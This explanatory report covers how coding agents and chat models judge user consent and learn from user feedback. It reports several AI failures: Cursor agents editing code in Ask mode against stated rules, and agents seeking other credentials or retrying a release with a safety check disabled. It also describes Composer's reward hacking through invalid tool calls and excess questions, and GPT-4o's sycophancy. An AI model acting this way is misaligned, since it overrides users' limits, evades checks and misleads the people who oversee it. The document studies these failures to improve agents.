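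Wallstreetcn reports that 62% of users had already turned off permission requests at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance. Of these users, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Such a program can run almost any other command, so the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first, but someone who writes it may only want to stop approving small scripts.

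A very broad permission rule is a signal of intent, and the user wants the harness to obey it, but it can permit much more than the user had in mind. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets these rules aside but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic explains that people often write broad rules for convenience, and that leaving them in place would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked.

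### Looking for consent in the conversation

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, dated 7 August 2026, announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscriptions a week later. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

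The classifier runs without asking the user to click to approve each action, so it has to judge consent from what the user has written. Its input is the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The agent's own prose is excluded because it might lead the classifier to conclude that the user had "implicitly approved" something. When Anthropic tried removing the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

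Its instructions are deliberately conservative. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user asks for it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than a request for a fix.

A quick first check looks at each action, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted:

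| | Ordinary actions blocked | Excessive actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check prevents about 800 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but lets more excessive actions through. With only 52 cases, the true rate at which the full system lets excessive actions through could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said or done earlier. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to the code, and the classifier treated this as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated one approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence", where the user did give approval, but for something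 smaller.

In the experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 (89%), far more than the testers did. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while they caught only six that it had allowed. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and the 52 real cases were harder because the user had often asked for something similar.

### Questions that lead to edits

An agent can also misjudge what it has permission to do before it asks, if it misunderstands what kind of remark the user is making. A question about the time may be a request to hurry up, and "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" is nearly always a request to unlock it. Linguists call these indirect speech acts, because the form of the sentence differs from what the speaker uses it to do.

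Programmers often ask agents ambiguous questions. "Isn't this hacky?" may be a sincere question from someone who didn't write the code, a complaint, or a request to rewrite it. In *One aspect of Cursor is absolutely broken*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to assess code that kept a program compatible with older versions, and adding "It seems hacky." The agent announced that it was removing the code and updating 230 lessons to match, without giving the assessment.

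The user was in Ask mode, which is for questions, and had written rules against edits without approval. In another exchange, the user asked why some boxes on a page had different heights, and the agent made them the same height. A different user reported in *Ask mode tries to behave like agent mode* that Cursor treated a question about code as a bug report, tried to change the code and then claimed to have done so.

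The two possible responses do different amounts of harm when they are wrong:

| What the user meant | The agent only answers | The agent edits at once |
|---|---|---|
| A question | The user gets what they wanted | The user has to find and undo the changes |
| A complaint | The user learns why the code is like that and can decide | The user may like the changes or not |
| A request | The user has to ask again | The user gets what they wanted |

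Taking the user literally works better here unless requests are much more common than questions. It even helps with many requests, because the answer may reveal that the ugly code has a purpose. It works less well for "can you fix this?", where a bare "yes" would be useless. An agent could treat "can you" as a request and "why is" as a question, but "It seems hacky" has neither form. The agent therefore has to rely on the situation, where the most useful clue is that the user had chosen Ask mode.

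The harness may be partly responsible for the failure in Ask mode. Cursor's staff said the attempted edits in the second report were a known bug, which they had fixed on 14 January 2026. They didn't explain whether the model had ignored its instructions or the harness had failed to convey the mode correctly. Other users thought the behaviour depended on the model, and one recommended GPT-4.1 because it made no changes unless a user told it to. When the first user asked the agent why it had acted this way, it replied that it assumed people wanted a fix. That fits the behaviour, but such explanations are unreliable.

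Anthropic's rule that "can we fix this?" is a question wouldn't prevent this sort of mistake, because in auto mode the agent can edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. These edits are exempt because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that stores earlier versions of the code. As a user in the Hacker News discussion pointed out, version control can restore only versions that somebody has saved. Claude Code doesn't save one automatically when it stops to ask, so an edit can overwrite an hour of the user's changes that haven't been saved there.

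### Counting unrequested actions

Complaints on a forum can't establish how often agents misread people. Counts of unrequested actions are more systematic, but they include much that has nothing to do with interpreting the user. Anthropic describes five examples from its internal log of incidents:

- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies.
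- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.
- After a login error, the agent searched the computer for other credentials.
- The agent tried to put a script on an outside website so that it could share it for debugging.
- When a safety check blocked a release, the agent tried again with the check turned off.

Only the first two cases depend on what the user's words meant. The agent that went looking for credentials understood its task well enough, but it used means nobody had authorised. Interpreting remarks and silences better would do little to prevent that.

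The same caution applies to Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Wallstreetcn reports that the company had a model rate the harm in sessions its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 7 for something like deleting records from a live database. At 7 or above, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't separate misunderstood requests from other causes.

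OverEager-Bench, a test with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, tests the question of permission more directly because it varied the wording. Agents took more unrequested actions when the researchers removed explicit wording about consent. This would happen if agents treated the lack of a stated limit as permission. But the benchmark counts every kind of unrequested action, and an explicit limit can also restrain an agent that understood the user and would otherwise have overstepped.

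### The case for initiative

An agent that always waits for an answer can also fail its user. Several people in the Hacker News discussion had started a long job, gone to bed or left the room, and returned to find Claude had stopped after a few minutes to ask a question. One thought agents should continue by default, since models are now good enough to choose an option that the user can correct later.

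A coding agent can sometimes do better by guessing than by waiting for an answer. Suppose a programmer starts an eight-hour job at bedtime and the agent has a question after five minutes. If it waits, it does almost no work overnight. If it guesses and is right 70% of the time, the work is ready on seven mornings out of ten. On the other three, the programmer discards the work and is roughly where waiting would have left them, apart from the cost of running the model and the time spent finding the mistake.

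That argument depends on being able to discard the work, so it doesn't cover an agent that has sent an email, deleted a file or changed a live system overnight. Even a user who liked the timer wanted questions about deletions and external systems to wait for an answer. Another pointed out that the agent used the same tool to ask for authorisation, missing information and preferences, which shouldn't all have the same time limit. An agent can usually guess a layout preference, but it can't learn a missing password from silence and shouldn't treat silence as permission to delete something.

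Permission requests also have drawbacks. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a software release to customers during which Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could run a command that reads logs, though the user had already approved the command several times in the same session. This is under-reading, since repeated approval of one harmless command is good evidence that the user doesn't mind it. Each further request also adds to the habit of clicking without reading, which made testers poor at noticing the dangerous command.

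Some users avoid the problem by telling the agent what their absence will mean. One in the Hacker News discussion writes messages such as "I'm going to go make dinner", followed by two hours' worth of work. When that user wants to stay involved, they ask the agent to bring back its results before making structural changes. Recent Claude models usually respect both kinds of instruction. The harness still receives no input during dinner, but the user has given the model a reason to continue.

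## Training a coding assistant on what users accept and keep

When a coding agent misjudges one user, the harm usually stays in that user's project. But if a company trains its model on users' behaviour and misinterprets that behaviour, the mistake affects everyone who uses the next version. Cursor trains two models partly this way: Tab, which suggests code while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks.

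### A reward for accepted suggestions

Tab predicts the programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move to another place in the file. This adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If Tab shows its prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

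$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below that level. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accept about as many suggestions as before but see fewer they don't want.

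### Careless acceptance

Pressing Tab is a command to insert the suggested code, but only indirect evidence that the programmer wants to keep it. A programmer may press Tab to indent a line just as a suggestion appears, or accept a long suggestion to read it properly, then delete it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers accept every suggestion they want and 10% of those they don't want. If they want a certain kind of suggestion 17% of the time, they accept it 25.3% of the time:

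$$0.17 + 0.10 \times 0.83 = 0.253$$

The expected reward is now slightly above zero, so Tab shows the suggestion. Without the careless acceptances, the expected reward would have been −0.08. The 25% threshold has in effect dropped to 16.7%, and about a third of the acceptances for this kind of suggestion are careless.

If Cursor knew the slip rate, it could compensate by changing the rewards to 0.675 and −0.325. This would raise the threshold to an acceptance rate of 32.5%, the rate expected for suggestions that programmers want 25% of the time. But programmers also reject suggestions they want, for instance because they have already typed half the line. If they also accepted only 60% of the suggestions they wanted, then under the original rewards Tab would show only suggestions with at least a 30% chance of being wanted, which would be too few. Cursor couldn't tell from acceptance counts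 alone which of these errors is larger.

### A new Composer every five hours

Most of Composer's training uses simulated coding sessions, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, therefore describe a second kind of training that uses real sessions:

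1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how users respond.
2. It converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new version, partly on tasks from its own engineers' work, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. It releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor judges the results partly by whether Composer's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the rate of edits kept rose by 2.28% and the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

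Jackson and colleagues don't describe the full reward. If the reward uses the same two measures, these results show that training changed what it was designed to change, but they are weaker evidence that users were better off. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have prevented some complaints.

### Why users keep edits and why they complain

Both measures have other possible causes:

| What the user does | Apparent meaning | Other possible causes |
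|---|---|---|
| Keeps an edit | The edit was good | The user hasn't read it, or other code now depends on it and removing it is more work |
| Removes an edit | The edit was bad | The user changed the plan, or only wanted to try something |
| Sends a dissatisfied message | The reply was bad | The user is refining a mostly good result, or is annoyed about something else |
| Sends no such message | The reply was good | The user gave up, or fixed the problem by hand |

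*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits, the versions developers save in a project's history. The share was 65.0% when an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues say the higher figure might reflect better code or "lower user scrutiny".

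The code written almost entirely by agents also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code. An automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Still, a reward for edits that persist would have favoured the sessions with the less secure code.

Complaints are just as hard to interpret, because users often correct the agent in sessions that go well. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, yet a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and human ratings of a sample were similar. The most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal but corrected the details.

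Studies even differ in what they mean by "persists". *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) points out that they differ in whether they count lines or whole files and whether they include code copied from elsewhere. One earlier study it reviews found that human code lasts longer than code from any agent studied, while another found that developers change some agents' code less often than human code.

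### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Training can raise a reward in ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so these calls could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call receives no penalty. The lack of a penalty didn't mean that users approved of the invalid calls, because Cursor had discarded those examples. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

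The second case involved clarifying questions, which are often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a question when an edit was risky, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. A user who gets an unnecessary question has no bad edit to remove, so the lack of a removal doesn't show whether they approved. Without a change to the reward, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often it made edits, and changed the reward.

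A reward of zero for doing nothing makes sense for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. Composer's users ask it to do a task, so avoiding the task is a failure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want to get something done. That helps only if users' displeasure affects the reward, and in these two cases it didn't. Cursor's later report on Composer 2 describes separate tests that don't depend on users complaining. They cover how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions it should answer without editing.

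Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user judges a finished result. But a single judgment on hundreds of steps doesn't show which step was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding short written hints at the point of a mistake, then training the model to act without the hint as it would have with it.

### Thumbs and hearts

A thumbs-up is deliberate, so slips are probably less common, but a company can still conclude too much from it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

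OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, since a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the reply. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

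User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group who tried it first seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and sided with the users. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, because both depended on how people felt about an answer soon after reading it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

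Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured a similar effect more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict which Meta AI replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train two versions of a chat model. They compared these with a version trained without the heart predictions.

| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
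|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye.

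Across ten earlier chat models, the heart predictor's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. It predicted users' behaviour well, but that behaviour depended partly on timing.

### Learning from users' replies

A user's written reply can explain what was wrong with an answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi took answers that users had complained about from two large collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewrites.

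Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short tasks. With WildChat data, for example, it raised one model's score from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered scores in all four comparisons, and the same model fell from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to look for unspoken wishes. If so, the training made models read too much into these requests.

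The labels were also unreliable. In fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. In LMSYS, users often gave praise to encourage a model that had agreed to do something harmful.

Filtering can help considerably. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on rewritten answers. Without filtering, it gained only 2.5 points on a test based on real users and 3.3 on standard tests. When other models removed poor examples, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The success therefore depended on which examples the filter removed as well as on the users' replies.

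A model can also judge for itself whether a reply is relevant. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model finds each token *yᵢ* of its own answer before and after it sees the user's next message *o*:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", receives a full sentence and complains. The extra words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so they get negative scores. If the user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the email's tokens get scores close to zero, because the second question has nothing to do with the email.

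With 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, the method raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard prompts, mainly mathematics and coding. With randomly chosen conversations, the helpfulness score rose to 50.7, but the hard-prompt score fell to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish well-meant replies from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

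*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that earlier studies underestimated the value of feedback because language models judged the results. The researchers introduced errors into good answers and asked models to improve them. Simulated feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. Feedback also helped with real chats, but when the large model solved the user's problem only with feedback, a language model judge preferred the successful answer just 34% of the time.

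The results for real chats are less certain, because the automatic check of whether an answer had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators. Another model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In one case, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training on that reply could lead the model to give vegan recipes to all users by default. This would be a broader version of the mistake a memory system makes when it stores a passing remark.

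### When errors average out

One defence of training on behaviour is that individual slips don't matter because there are so many users. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's training is noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a mathematical version of the argument. They analyse a method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let

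$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad answer})$$

If *p* is the share of bad answers, it changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything except *J* is positive. Bad answers therefore become rarer whenever *J* is above zero, and random errors only slow this down. If *J* is below zero, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in its rewards.

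In the invented Tab example, *J* is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, so training would still favour wanted suggestions over unwanted ones. But Tab also chooses whether to show a suggestion at all, and careless acceptances raise the reward for showing one, while the reward for showing nothing is always exactly zero. Collecting more data would not remove this bias, because the measured acceptance rate approaches 25.3%, although users want only 17% of suggestions. The measured rate could easily be eight percentage points away from 25.3% after 100 displays, and would probably be within a tenth of a point of it after a million.

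Random errors can also do harm when data are scarce. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a common procedure that generates many answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Randomly corrupting 25% of the reward model's training labels made reward hacking more pronounced, and this was more apparent when the reward model had fewer training examples.

Averaging fails more seriously when some outputs systematically lead to more slips than others. Suppose users want 30% of short suggestions and 20% of long ones, and accept all the ones they want. They also accept 5% of the short suggestions they don't want and 20% of the long ones, which take more effort to check. The acceptance rates are then 33.5% for short suggestions and 36% for long ones, so training favours long suggestions although users want them less often. Removing acceptances that look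 unlikely, as some recommender systems do with clicks, wouldn't help much because these slips are predictable and so don't look unlikely.

Heart reactions were a misleading signal for Meta because users tended to give them at the same point in a conversation. A model rewarded for edits that users keep might similarly learn to make changes that are hard to remove, though Cursor hasn't reported this.

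A systematic error doesn't always lead to reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge model various biases and used its scores as rewards. When the judge favoured certain words or answers that praised themselves, the measured reward kept rising while the true quality stalled or fell. A bias towards a certain tone had no such effect on one dataset, and neither did a bias towards a certain format on another. The researchers could tell which biases led to reward hacking because they also had scores from an unbiased judge, which a company training on its users' behaviour doesn't automatically have.

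## How interpretive charity can be calibrated and tested

A company needs to decide what a good interpretation would be before it can tell whether its model reads too much into users' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, and each uses its own in training.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should take account of the goals behind a request. For example, a model asked to shorten a letter of complaint would be too literal if it just cut off the end, and too liberal if it softened the complaint. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse, but to take special care before a destructive action, when stopping to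 ask is most likely to be worth the time.

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on two ways this can go wrong. A model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases its user didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what the user really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model can mention this, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will later think as a decision the user has already made.

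KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also summarises the new version's section on memory and other context. A model shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, so the woman who wanted a strong beat for her run wouldn't get drum music at bedtime. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed.

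Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction advise designers that a system uncertain about a user's goals should either find out what they are or "gracefully degrade" its service, meaning do less. For example, a text editor might underline a doubtful word instead of replacing it. Microsoft also recommends learning from users' actions over time, which is useful but carries the risk that OpenAI's rule about one-off requests is meant to reduce.

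None of this specifies how sure a model must be before it acts. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. The bill with new bank details may have the same problem, since changed details are a common sign of fraud and a mistaken payment is hard to recover. A bill from a regular supplier that is 15% higher than usual would be a harder case.

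### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Lumière, proposed a more exact rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to add an appointment to the calendar. It then went ahead, asked, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value.

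In a simplified version of the rule, *p* is the probability that the user wants the act, *B* the benefit if they do, *C* the harm if they don't, and *k* the cost of asking:

$$V_{\text{act}} = pB - (1-p)C \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = pB - k \qquad V_{\text{nothing}} = 0$$

Asking secures the benefit if the user wants the act and avoids the harm if they don't, but it has a downside of *k* either way. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing if *p* is above *k*/*B*, and acting is better than asking if *p* is above 1 − *k*/*C*.

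Suppose a tap on an item in the invented shop has a 38% chance of meaning "wanted". Let *B* be 1 and *k* be 0.2, so that the burden of a question on the user is a fifth of what the act is worth to them. The table shows the expected value of each option for an act that does a lot of harm when unwanted, such as ordering something the customer can't return, and for one that does little, such as showing a larger picture.

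| Option | Harm of 9 if unwanted | Harm of 0.1 if unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −5.20 | 0.32 |
| Ask | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The system should ask before ordering but show the larger picture at once, even though the evidence about the customer is the same. With a harm of 9, it should ask whenever *p* is between 20% and about 98%. With a harm of 0.1, it should never ask, because acting is better when *p* is above 9% and doing nothing is better below that.

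A system rarely has exact values for *B* and *C*, but it may not need them. At 38%, the best option changes from acting to asking when *C* reaches about 0.32. For many acts, even a rough estimate of the harm will be clearly above or below that figure.

The burden of asking also varies, from a few seconds for a programmer at the keyboard to a night's lost work for one who has gone to bed. If *k* is above 0.38, asking about the tap is worse than doing nothing.

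An assistant can often take a fourth option and do part of what the user may want. Suppose it is 38% sure that the user wants it to reply to an email, and sending an unwanted reply would cause a harm of 9. A draft that the user can send or delete might provide 80% of the benefit and cause a harm of only 0.1. Its expected value is 0.24, compared with 0.18 for asking. Drafting is one way to degrade gracefully in Microsoft's sense, and it fits Anthropic's preference for easily reversed choices.

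### When the answer is unreliable

The rule so far assumes that people always answer correctly. Let *a* be the probability that someone who wants the act says yes, and *e* the probability that someone who doesn't want it says yes anyway, which is the slip rate of the answer. The value of asking becomes

$$V_{\text{ask}} = paB - (1-p)eC - k$$

If the harm is 9 and everyone who wants the act says yes, asking is better than doing nothing only when *e* is below 3.2%. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, asking is worth −4.62, only slightly better than acting without asking and worse than doing nothing, so the system should do nothing.

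Before deleting a folder, an agent could ask the user to type the folder's name, which takes longer but is hard to do out of habit. If this raised the penalty for asking to 0.25 and lowered *e* to 1%, asking would be worth 0.07, which is again better than doing nothing.

A harness also needs a rule for silence. Counting silence as a yes, as Claude Code's timer in effect did, raises *e* for every question the user didn't see, while counting it as a no lowers *a* instead. When the possible harm is 9 and the possible benefit is 1, wrongly assuming a no does much less damage than wrongly assuming a yes.

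Frequent questions also make the answers less reliable, since the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The drawbacks of asking about something trivial therefore include less reliable answers from the user later.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A system that follows this rule still needs a good estimate of *p*. A matched-pair test examines this by giving the system two inputs that differ in one feature and comparing what it does. The test needs some features that ought to make a difference and some that ought not to, as in these invented examples:

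| Starting point | Change that shouldn't matter | Change that should |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has had a rash for "a few days" | "a few dyas" | "a few months" |
| A caller asks for a flight to Rome | A two-second pause before "Rome" | "Rome, no, Milan" |
| An agent asks whether it may delete a folder | The user clicks on the window to bring it to the front | The user clicks "Yes" |
| The user has a meeting with Priya on Tuesday | The user opens the calendar and closes it again | "Priya can't do Tuesdays any more" |

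A system that ignored everything its users did could get full marks on a test containing only typos, pauses and stray clicks, and one that reacted to everything could get full marks on a test containing only corrections and hints. Each of these useless systems would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each kind of behaviour. The tester should therefore count a row as passed only if the system handles all three versions properly, much as PairPref counted a preference as handled only if the model was right in both situations.

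*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM that makes one small change to a text at a time, such as adding a typo or doubling a space. Most of its 68 kinds of change give exactly the same result when repeated with the same settings, so two research groups can test different models on identical typos.

A typo counts as a harmless change only if it preserves the meaning. Tran had a language model judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing. It rated the meaning as the same in every pair that differed only in layout, but in just 74% of those with word changes, such as typos and dropped words. A system that reacts to the other 26% may be right to do so. People should check such pairs and move any real changes of meaning, such as "21 days" for "12 days", to the other half of the test.

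The tester also has to compare the results pair by pair. When Tran replaced words in science questions with words people often confuse them with, around fifty answers changed on every model. Each model's accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The tester should also subtract the variation between repeated runs of the unchanged version, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with patients' messages.

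Perturber changes only text, so a tester who wants to see how an assistant handles stray clicks or pauses has to alter what the harness or microphone receives. For pauses, He and colleagues inserted silences into the middle of recorded sentences.

### The same words in different situations

"Priya can't do Tuesdays any more" can be a request to move the meeting or just news, depending on the situation. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested this kind of difference by keeping a question the same and changing who asks it and why. A stern father who asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming is telling her to stop playing, but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is admitting that she hasn't done hers.

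For each situation, a model had to choose among five interpretations, most of which would have been right in another situation. On 400 hard examples, twelve models, all now old, scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in the paper's table of results, although the introduction lists the best score as GPT-4o's 76%.

The models often chose an interpretation that was too strong. In one example, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

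These figures probably overstate the gap between people and models. Arai and Ren chose the hard examples partly because people and models had disagreed about them, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept only examples on which at least four of five people agreed. If the human average comes from those same people, it could hardly have been below 80%.

Arai and Ren also cite earlier studies in which models made the opposite mistake of interpreting indirect remarks too literally. A single accuracy score can't distinguish the two mistakes. A tester could mark each wrong option in advance as weaker or stronger than the right one, then count how often a system errs in each direction.

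### Requests that agents miss

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, measured how often email assistants miss what users want. They rewrote requests in different styles, for instance as a hint instead of a question or command, without changing the task or any details. A language model checked that each rewrite still asked for the same thing. Two of the researchers examined 120 of the rewrites and agreed with each other every time on whether the rewrite preserved the intent.

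The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with the changes in percentage points.

| Task | Success with the original wording | Change with indirect requests | Change with formal requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from an email archive | 92.8% | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| Use the right tools in a conversation | 52.7% | −22.4 | −13.9 |
| Carry out an email task | 90.7% | −10.7 | −12.2 |

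Every drop except the 1.0-point one was statistically significant. Casual wording had no significant effect on any task. Formal rewrites often moved the request into a subordinate clause, which may have made it easier to overlook.

The agents mostly failed by doing too little. In the conversations, when the wording was indirect, the share of necessary tool calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 percentage points. The rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points, an increase that could easily have been chance. In the email tasks, formal wording raised the share in which the agent took no action from 0.4% to 12.2% and lowered the share in which it made an unwanted change from 8.9% to 4.8%. A tester who looked only at unwanted changes would have concluded that formal wording improved the agent's performance. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting missing actions and unsupported actions separately.

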